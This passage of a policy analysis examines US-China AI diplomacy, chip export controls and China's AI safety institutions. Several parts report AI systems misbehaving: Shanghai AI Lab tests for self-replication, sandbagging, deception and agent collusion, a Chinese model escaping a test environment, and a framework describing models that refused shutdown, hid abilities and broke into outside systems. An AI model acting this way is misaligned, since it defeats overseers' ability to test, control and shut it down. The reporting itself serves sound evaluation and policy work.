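| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres | Chinese ministries promise to respond |

Nvidia got round the first rules by slowing the links between its chips to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these chips, the H800, for its language model. In 2023 the Bureau responded with a new measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The old limit of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits became a score of 4,800. Some chips with lower scores also needed a licence if their performance was high for their area. The Bureau explained that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export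 Compliance Daily.

The second Trump administration treated the controls partly as a source of revenue. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) argues that the 15 per cent levy on H20 sales muddled national security with trade and revenue. A January 2026 rule ended the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips, according to Mayer Brown (2026), and a separate proclamation put a 25 per cent tariff on them.

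Few H200s reached China at first. In July, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that a Commerce Department official had told Congress of a "very small quantity". By then Washington was no longer the main obstacle. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing let the chips in only case by case, and by early November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Later that month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

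The November 2026 rule addresses Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of buying them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total score of 12 million, equal to 2,500 chips at the 2022 limit. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore drafting new chip restrictions at about the time he was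 negotiating an AI incident channel with Beijing.

### What Chinese officials complained about

By a rough count, three of four official Chinese statements on AI or chips from May 2024 to November 2026 contain complaints. The complaints are all about American restrictions, and none is about talk of a race.

In its account of the Geneva meeting, China's Foreign Ministry protested against US "restrictions and repression" in AI, as translated in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) took this to mean the chip controls. The phrase could also refer to Washington's blacklisting of Chinese AI companies and President Biden's order limiting American investment in the sector. When the ministry announced the new dialogue on 19 May 2026, its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, made no complaint in the remarks Xinhua published.

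The other two statements came on 17 November 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department announced the new chip rule. Guo called the rule economic coercion and accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

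Both ministries also accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, which is close to a complaint about securitization. Chinese officials objected both to the controls and to the American habit of calling ordinary trade a security matter to justify them, so they did not treat the two as separate grievances.

The count has weaknesses. None of the four statements explains why the Geneva talks had no successor, and officials asked about a chip rule will naturally talk about chips. Diplomats also tend to complain about things the other side can change, and an American administration can withdraw a rule but can't stop senators and company heads from talking about a race.

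Private conversations also suggest that export controls mattered more than rhetoric. An American contributor to the conservative website Townhall (2026) met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists, and found that their complaints always came in the same order: export controls, limits on remote computing, and the blacklisting of companies. They then asked to "shift the conversation from competition to managed risk", so they also cared how Americans described the relationship, though they raised it last. The contributor believes that Trump's China policy is working and may have welcomed complaints about its effects. The clearest Chinese complaint about language remains the one Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, that the White House's talk of a race had weakened the advocates of safety rules.

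### How the framing could act through the controls

If the race framing helped bring about the export controls, it was an indirect cause of whatever Chinese reluctance they produced, even if no Chinese official ever read an American essay on AI. Social scientists call this mediation. Showing that the controls caused the reluctance would therefore not rule out the framing as a cause.

How much the race framing is to blame for the effects of the export controls depends on what Washington would have done without it. As an invented example, suppose the controls cut the chance of a second round of talks from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. Suppose also that Washington was 90 per cent likely to impose them with the framing and 60 per cent likely without it. The framing then raised the chance of controls by 30 percentage points, which lowered the chance of talks by 12 points (30 per cent of 40). If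 Washington would have imposed the same controls anyway, the framing caused none of the loss, however angry the controls made Beijing.

The official reasons for the 2022 rules partly support the link between framing and controls. Kendler repeated Sullivan's view that the United States should no longer settle for a relative advantage in advanced chips and should seek "as large of a lead as possible", and she said the new rules were meant to achieve that. This aim is close to race framing because it treats Chinese progress as a loss for America whatever China does with the chips. She then quoted the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which had called for tighter controls. Several people who wrote the rules had argued for such controls as researchers.

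But Kendler's other reasons were military planning, electronic warfare, surveillance and disinformation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) listed weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. A government with no notion of an AI race could have restricted chips on these grounds. It might have restricted only particular buyers, as the first Trump administration mostly did when it blacklisted Huawei and other companies. There is also a military argument for banning sales to the whole country, though, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military research, so the army may end up using a chip sold to a private company.

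The race framing therefore probably affected how broad the controls were more than whether any existed. Very little of Beijing's reluctance is due to the framing if a narrower rule would have drawn just as much protest, but much more of it is if the breadth of the rules convinced Chinese officials that Washington wanted to hold back their whole economy.

### Controls without a race behind them

Beijing's reactions to controls with other purposes can help separate the causes. In May 2025 Washington told makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. This control seems to have been mainly leverage in a trade dispute, and Beijing negotiated its removal. Another useful comparison would be a purely military control, such as one that covered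 only chips for missile guidance and left civilian AI alone. If Beijing resented such a rule as much as the 2022 rules, the American motive would matter little to it.

The summer of 2025 had the opposite combination of harsher language and looser controls. The White House published an AI Action Plan about winning a race in the same month that it licensed the H20. Chinese regulators responded by raising doubts about the chip's security, and the Congressional Research Service thinks Beijing may use those doubts to press for better chips. These events don't show whether controls or rhetoric caused Chinese reluctance, because Washington was not offering talks on AI that Beijing could have refused.

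### What each explanation predicts for 2026

Washington offered talks in 2026. If export controls had been the decisive obstacle, Beijing should have refused any dialogue that left chips out, or demanded relief from the controls as a condition of taking part. If the rhetoric had been decisive, Beijing should have refused for as long as the White House declared a race for dominance. The argument that the race framing caused Chinese reluctance indirectly, by leading Washington to restrict chips, predicts the same Chinese behaviour as the controls explanation.

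Beijing agreed to AI talks that left out chip controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) noted that the controls were absent from the May summit, at which the presidents agreed to a dialogue. Washington also kept them out of the September talks in New York, although according to Stanciuc they were what Beijing had "most consistently wanted reopened". The two governments still agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel within a week.

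Defenders of the controls explanation can cite Washington's easing of its H200 policy in January. Hardly any chips had arrived by the summer, but Beijing may have valued the gesture or hoped for more. China's response to the new rule in November is harder for them to explain. The rule tightened the controls after the AI dialogue had begun, yet neither Chinese ministry threatened to leave the dialogue. Two days after the rule, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). The next day, he and Trump met on friendly terms.

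So neither the controls nor the language was enough to prevent regular talks in 2026. This is weaker evidence about 2024 than it seems, because other things had changed. Claude Mythos had shown what an AI model could do to a bank's software. Beijing also had a trade truce to protect, which runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It may have tolerated the chip rule to keep tariffs lower, and it could still let the talks fade without announcing anything.

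### Whether Beijing still wanted relief

MLex suggests that chips were missing from the May summit partly because Beijing felt less urgency about them as China became more self-sufficient. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over the home market by the time the first H200s arrived. This would explain why chips dominated China's side of the talks in Geneva but did not hold up the 2026 talks. It also implies that the controls obstructed cooperation for a time, then lost some of that effect as Chinese industry adapted.

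The export controls probably sped up China's adaptation but did not start it, since Beijing had set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds that the controls accelerated Chinese investment and workarounds.

Beijing may still want relief from export controls, despite the H200 chips piling up in Hong Kong. Chinese technology companies wanted those chips, but their own government held them back. In August 2025 Beijing was reportedly still pressing Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own advanced AI chips. A government that wants to be independent has good reason to turn away finished American chips while still asking for the parts and machines to make its own. On this reading, the controls Beijing minded most were still in force when it agreed to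 talk, and Washington was loosening the ones it minded least.

### Chips for safety

If export controls were the obstacle, Washington could have eased them in return for Chinese safety measures. Singer wants Washington to keep rejecting this "chips for safety" exchange. He argues that both countries already have an interest in managing the most extreme risks. If so, Washington need not ease the controls to get Beijing to manage them.

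American officials long objected more generally to bargaining over any export controls because, they said, national security was not for sale. That position is harder to defend now that the Trump administration has granted software export licences in exchange for Chinese magnets and taken a share of Nvidia's sales to China.

Others reject the exchange because they think safety depends on America's lead. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes a memo in which Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out their products and both governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, assumes that a leader will use its lead to be careful. Bessent made a similar argument about diplomacy, telling CNBC that he doubted the two sides would be having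 the same discussions if China were far ahead, but he did not say how much of the lead came from the controls.

The best argument for trading export controls for Chinese safety commitments is that the controls are losing their value. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* concludes that they have slowed China's progress but are only delaying the day when it catches up. That is a reason to trade them while China still wants them lifted. Licences also suit a gradual deal, because Washington could approve a fixed number of chips each quarter and stop if China failed to carry out the safety tests it had promised. But the controls' limited effect can also be an argument against the trade. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) holds that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and if so, Beijing has less reason to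 make concessions to have them removed.

The deal would also be unequal, because China would keep the chips it had already received even if it later abandoned the tests, and it could use them to train the models that worried Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander list the relation between the dialogue and the chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle.

Race framing gives a reason to refuse such a trade, since chips help the rival catch up. But in January 2026, an administration that openly described AI as a race agreed to consider H200 chip sales to China in return for tariff revenue and conditions on the buyers, with no Chinese promise on AI safety. It was evidently willing to let China have better chips on some terms, so either it did not much want safety commitments from Beijing or it did not believe Beijing would keep them.

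## What China's AI safety institutions show about its willingness

Any agreement on AI risk, whether or not it covers chips, depends on the Chinese government wanting to reduce that risk. Since 2023 Chinese officials, companies and institutes have produced many rules, pledges and test results in the name of AI safety, but some of these would probably exist even if the government cared only about its reputation. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a text on AI *anquan* may be about AI escaping human control, hackers or criticism of the Communist Party.

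### Cheap and costly signals

A signal of concern about AI risk is strong evidence of that concern if an insincere government would be unlikely to send it. A speech is weak evidence because an insincere government could give one as readily as a sincere one. A rule that keeps a profitable model off the market is stronger evidence because it costs money and might set the country back in the competition, so a government that does not fear the model has little reason to impose it.

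Publishing a safety framework is much weaker evidence that Beijing is serious about extreme risks than halting a leading Chinese model on safety grounds would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American official starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is serious. If a serious government would publish a framework 90 per cent of the time and an unserious one 80 per cent of the time, publication should raise the official's estimate to only 53 per cent. If Beijing then halted a leading model, which a serious government might do half the time and an unserious one 5 per cent of the time, the estimate should rise to 92 per cent.

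The expense or effort behind a measure isn't enough to show concern about AI safety, because a government may have adopted it for another reason, such as censorship. A text that took little effort can also be informative if it was written for officials at home, since its writers had less reason to impress foreigners. The table grades six Chinese measures by what they reveal about Beijing's concern with extreme risks, such as AI-designed weapons or loss of control over AI.

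| Measure | What it requires | Who enforces it | Main subject | Signal on extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on generative AI, July 2023 | Safety assessment of models; filing before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Political content | Weak: the cost serves censorship |
| Party plenum decision, July 2024 | Officials must build a system of AI safety oversight | The Party | Unspecified | Cheap, but addressed to officials |
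| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Nothing binding | Nobody, until regulators turn it into standards | Content and extreme risks | Cheap, but mainly for a domestic audience |
| Company commitments, December 2024 | Safety testing, by voluntary promise | Nobody | Extreme risks, in language close to foreign pledges | Cheap |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | Nothing of developers | Nobody | International talks, including on extreme risks | Cheap |
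| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, July 2025 | A halt to models that cross a red line | Nobody | Extreme risks | Cheap for Beijing, modest effort by the lab |

### The binding rules and political content

The only measure in the table backed by a regulator is mainly about censorship. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the 2023 rules make companies assess their models mostly to keep politically sensitive material out of the answers. A company must also file a model with the Cyberspace Administration before it can legally launch it in China, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

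Under a later standard, in force since November 2025, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed every month, and safeguards against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and assured it that the government protects Uyghur culture.

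Companies pay for this testing, and the government accepts less useful chatbots as a result. So Beijing will burden its AI industry to protect the Party's rule, but that doesn't show it would do the same to prevent an AI-designed pandemic. Singer and colleagues report that Beijing softened even the censorship rules after the first draft, giving development and security equal weight in the final version because the leadership wanted growth after the Covid lockdowns.

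The rules did give Beijing the legal power to keep a dangerous model off the Chinese market. If the leadership came to fear loss of control, regulators could add that risk to the tests companies already had to pass. In 2023 Beijing was therefore better able to carry out an agreement on model testing than its interest in the subject suggested.

### From the plenum to the safety framework

In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, where the leadership sets its economic and social plans for the next five years, called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision named no particular AI risks, but it placed the goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In the *People's Daily*, a senior official in Jiangsu province then called for research on "frontier safety technology". Provincial officials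 look to such decisions for instructions, so the plenum may have made work on extreme risks easier, though it committed nobody to a particular rule.

Two months later the standards committee TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration. The framework includes the risk that a future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls this the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind. The September 2025 revision added the risk that terrorists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommended that developers leave sensitive material on such weapons out of training data, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for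 emergencies.

None of this is binding, and part of the purpose was diplomatic. According to the introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the committee wanted to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments and others. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that the revised version was mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first version had also led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months.

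That makes the framework better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners. But the first standards to follow it covered labels for AI-generated content, and Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain central to Chinese regulation.

### Company promises and an institute without staff

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had drawn up under the industry ministry's guidance. The commitments closely resembled those AI developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May, when the signatories promised to publish risk thresholds and act if a model crossed them. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) took this resemblance as a sign of convergence. China Media Project objects that ten of the seventeen had contributed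 to the content standard, which lists 31 risks, so they knew what "safety" meant to their regulator. Companies can test their models for both bioweapons risks and dissent, but only the test for dissent determines whether they may launch a chatbot in China.

The record of compliance supports the sceptics. DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had fulfilled them by then, though it also describes compliance elsewhere as patchy.

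The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. In mid-2025 the Chinese association had no visible staff or budget of its own, tested no models, and had a website only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mainly to have a voice in international discussions.

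This committed Beijing to almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of willingness to cooperate. But the association did give more standing to people who had been warning about AI within China. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Another leading figure, Xue Lan, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Beijing could have chosen less outspoken people if it had only wanted a body to reassure other countries.

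### Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks

The most substantial Chinese work on extreme risks came from Shanghai AI Lab in July 2025. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes the lab as a government-backed institution that exists mainly to support China's AI industry. Working with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, the lab wrote a framework for managing frontier risks and then applied it to real models.

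The framework has two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. Developers may release a model in the green zone, below the yellow line, under routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, developers must suspend its development, release or both. A model's zone depends on where people use it, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do.

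Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported tests of 18 models, of which eight were Chinese, nine American and one French. The researchers checked, for example, whether a model could copy itself to another machine without supervision, and whether it deliberately did badly in tests to hide what it could do.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
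| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | Tested, but not assigned to a zone |

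No model crossed a red line. Newer ones, however, scored worse on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that the findings "rhyme with those that come out of Western labs". According to Singer, Clark also found them similar to Anthropic's own results. Some similarity was to be expected because the Shanghai researchers tested two of Anthropic's models and used evaluation software from the British safety institute. The comparison is better evidence that Chinese researchers shared Western concerns and methods than that they independently confirmed Western results.

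It is also weak evidence about the Chinese government, which did not require anyone to run these tests or act on them. Another state institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had a safety benchmark whose topics included "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But the benchmark's May 2025 update reported only how often models made things up, as the newsletter ChinAI noted. Still, by mid-2025 Beijing had people it could have sent to a meeting to discuss tests for extreme risks in detail, which the Americans said had been lacking in Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab has continued the work. Its February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers harder cyberattacks and AI agents whose behaviour gets worse as they add to their own memory and tools.

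### AI as an economic tool

While these researchers studied extreme risks, the government's main plans for AI were about growth. The AI+ initiative does not mention general AI, and the 2026 five-year plan mentions it only cautiously. The magazine Transformer compares AI+ to Internet+, a 2015 programme to spread the internet through existing industries, and says the most urgent aims of AI+ are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told the magazine that Party leaders ask what a technology can do for their economic, political and social goals "five years from now".

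Investment is consistent with this. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI argues that putting existing AI into wide use suits a country with strong industry and plenty of sector-specific data. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, so some of their restraint may be involuntary.

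All this is good evidence against the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence, but it is also evidence against the claim that Beijing was eager for an agreement on extreme risks. A government that sees AI as a technology like electricity has little reason to put diplomatic effort into the risk of machines escaping control, and it will count limits on AI development as lost growth. So when critics of the race framing cite AI+ to show that China is not racing, they make it harder to argue that China was ready to bargain.

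They could reply that a government with no plans to build superintelligence would lose little by promising not to. That may be true of a promise without verification, which would resemble the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Verified limits would be harder to accept because they would have to apply to something inspectors can measure, such as computing power. Such limits could also restrict the models that China wants in its factories and hospitals, since companies train those models on the same chips.

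### China's willingness in 2023, 2024 and 2025

In 2023 China was willing to endorse a broad text on extreme risks at Bletchley and, after some hesitation, to agree to talks. Little at home suggested that it wanted more. The science ministry had asked developers in its 2021 ethical norms to keep AI under human control, but the regulator focused on political content. Beijing had not yet worked out what it thought about the risks, and this was at least part of the obstacle to a serious agreement that year.

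Beijing's position changed during 2024, mostly after the Geneva talks in May. At those talks, Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed runaway AI as academic. In August, Sheehan wrote for the Carnegie Endowment that there was growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials were changing their view of AI safety. Four months after the talks, the Cyberspace Administration published a framework that included a runaway AI scenario. A second round that autumn could have started from a Chinese text on loss of control, which was not available at Geneva. By then Beijing was probably willing to exchange views on extreme risks, but there was still no sign that it would limit what its companies built.

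By 2025 the concern had reached the top of the Party. In April the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that a national emergency plan that year put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. The paper infers that officials may expect mass casualties, but the category alone is weak evidence for that. Party leaders were also celebrating DeepSeek's success, and Sheehan and Singer judged that they still gave development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

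Beijing showed more interest in extreme risks in 2025 than before, just as the Trump administration was turning away from the subject. The argument that the race framing prevented regular talks and exchanges on testing looks most plausible for that year. In March, Washington also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's founding members, on a trade blacklist. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage Americans from working with the academy on safety.

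### Stronger signals in 2026

American models gave Beijing a more immediate reason to worry in 2026. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. China's own models were also becoming harder to contain. In August, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

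The signal that required the biggest sacrifice came from a company, Z.ai. It usually lets anyone download its models, which helps it compete with richer American developers. In August it delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 and gave safety as the reason. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly done this. Concordia has since worked closely with Z.ai, and staff from both wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The delay also helped advertise a model that Z.ai was comparing with Anthropic's best.

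Government pressure may have contributed. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese open models, while Z.ai's founder argued that security comes from openness. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Holding back such models would hurt Chinese developers, because free downloads have won them users around the world.

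Regulators have also become more specific. Under joint guidelines from May 2026, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by AI agents, and users should make the final decisions. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main economic planning body, said China was speeding up work on an AI law and wanted developers to disclose safety incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods and supervised trials to reduce the burden on companies, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网). But enforcement still concentrates on older concerns. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement to content labels and rules for particular industries.

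The clearest official statement of Beijing's priorities is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published eleven days before the two governments announced their AI dialogue. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke into outside systems. It also considers whether self-improving AI could advance beyond human control, and calls for shared rules on catastrophic risk. But it makes innovation the "first priority", and its list of safety risks includes the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off chips and software, so talks based on the framework would include American chip controls.

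## The reply that Beijing's own conduct ruled out agreement

One reply to critics of the race framing is that Beijing, even if it worries about AI, is a poor partner for an agreement because it treats dialogue with Washington as a favour and withdraws it to punish unrelated American acts. If so, Beijing would have walked out at the next crisis over Taiwan even if American officials had never mentioned a race. The fourth premise of the foreclosure argument, that an agreement was otherwise available, would then fail for any agreement meant to last.

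The reply can hold even if Chinese leaders are sincere about AI, as long as Washington wants talks more than Beijing does, because Beijing then loses little by cutting them off. Sullivan's remark that Chinese leaders were in much less of a hurry suggests that Washington did want AI talks more in 2023 and 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to see the earlier AI talks partly as a "cooperation pillar" that would help steady the whole relationship, much like talks on climate change. The comparison is worrying because Beijing suspended the climate talks in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan.

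Some American hawks believe that China joins AI talks to buy time while it catches up, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). If that was the plan, it has not worked, since Washington kept its chip controls off the agenda and tightened them again in November 2026.

### Four cases from 2022 to 2024

| Date | What Beijing did | What came before | What followed |
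|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Military and drugs contacts resumed from November 2023 |
| February 2023 | Refused a call from the US defence secretary | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The two defence chiefs held no substantive talks until April 2024 |
| July 2024 | Put off further talks on nuclear arms control | American arms sales to Taiwan | The two countries and Russia announced a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026 |
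| September 2024 | Declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI in Seoul | No obvious American act | Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons with Biden in November 2024 |

The best evidence for this reply is *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), which lists China's responses to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It suspended cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance, illegal migration and climate change. Her visit concerned none of these subjects. The announcement came two months before the first broad chip controls and nearly four months before ChatGPT, so talk of an AI race can have had little influence on it. China Daily reported that a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the measures a "necessary warning". Meetings on safety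 at sea help both armed forces avoid collisions, so Beijing accepted some extra danger to its own ships and pilots to make its point. It might one day accept similar danger by suspending an AI incident channel.

On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and nearly a week later Wei's ministry explained that Washington had "failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that nobody answered when the Americans tried their special hotline for such moments.

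An AI alert might fare better, because it would normally come from the country whose system had failed, and the other side would want to hear the explanation. But when American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US had to explain the bombing, and its officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts either, as *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) points out.

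In the nuclear case, Beijing stated its conditions openly. On 17 July 2024, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was putting off a new round of talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and would keep communicating only if Washington respected China's "core interests". *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages, worth just over $1 billion, that the State Department had approved since the previous round in November 2023.

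Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts that arms sales were the whole reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (Kulacki, 2024), he writes that the Americans went into the November round hoping to learn more about China's nuclear forces, while the Chinese wanted a sign that Washington might give up "strategic competition". Neither side got what it wanted. He also quotes a Chinese expert who had taken part in unofficial nuclear talks for years and had "lost heart" because the United States had "completed its domestic mobilization against China". This is close to the foreclosure argument, but the expert was talking about American hostility in general, not about AI.

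### American provocations and Chinese pretexts

Beijing can answer that all three of its withdrawals followed American acts. Washington also breaks off contact over unrelated conduct. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing when a Chinese balloon appeared over Montana, and the United States ended its nuclear talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Although this makes Beijing's behaviour less unusual, an agreement would have been no more durable. An American president cannot stop a Speaker of the House from travelling, and Washington has sold arms to Taiwan for decades, so both kinds of provocation were likely to recur. Few people in Washington would trade either away. Before Xi's visit in September 2026, the conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Trump to make clear that arms sales to Taiwan were not a bargaining chip with Beijing.

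Later events fit this reply less well. During 2024 the two militaries resumed all three of the talks that Beijing had cancelled. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 that cooperation on drugs and on the return of illegal immigrants, both on the 2022 list, had produced good results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments had agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications.

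Beijing was also selective about which talks it put off. In April 2024 Biden signed a law that included $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan, and Chinese officials still came to Geneva in May to talk about AI. In July Beijing put off the nuclear talks, yet in August Wang Yi agreed to a second round on AI. Perhaps Beijing valued the AI talks more, or perhaps it kept them going because they required so little of it. If the second explanation is right, Beijing would have been more likely to suspend a more demanding AI agreement.

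### The Seoul blueprint

China sent a delegation to the Seoul summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, held on 9 and 10 September 2024, but did not endorse its "blueprint for action". Of the 96 countries represented, 61, including the United States, endorsed it and about 30 did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. China had endorsed a "call to action" at the previous summit, in The Hague in 2023.

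Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that officials considered the new text more action-oriented than the old one. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* notes that it included a passage on stopping terrorists and others from using AI to spread weapons of mass destruction, and another on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The second passage was the basis for the headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). But the blueprint could not have banned anything because it was not legally binding, and nine weeks later, in Lima, Xi accepted the principle that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons.

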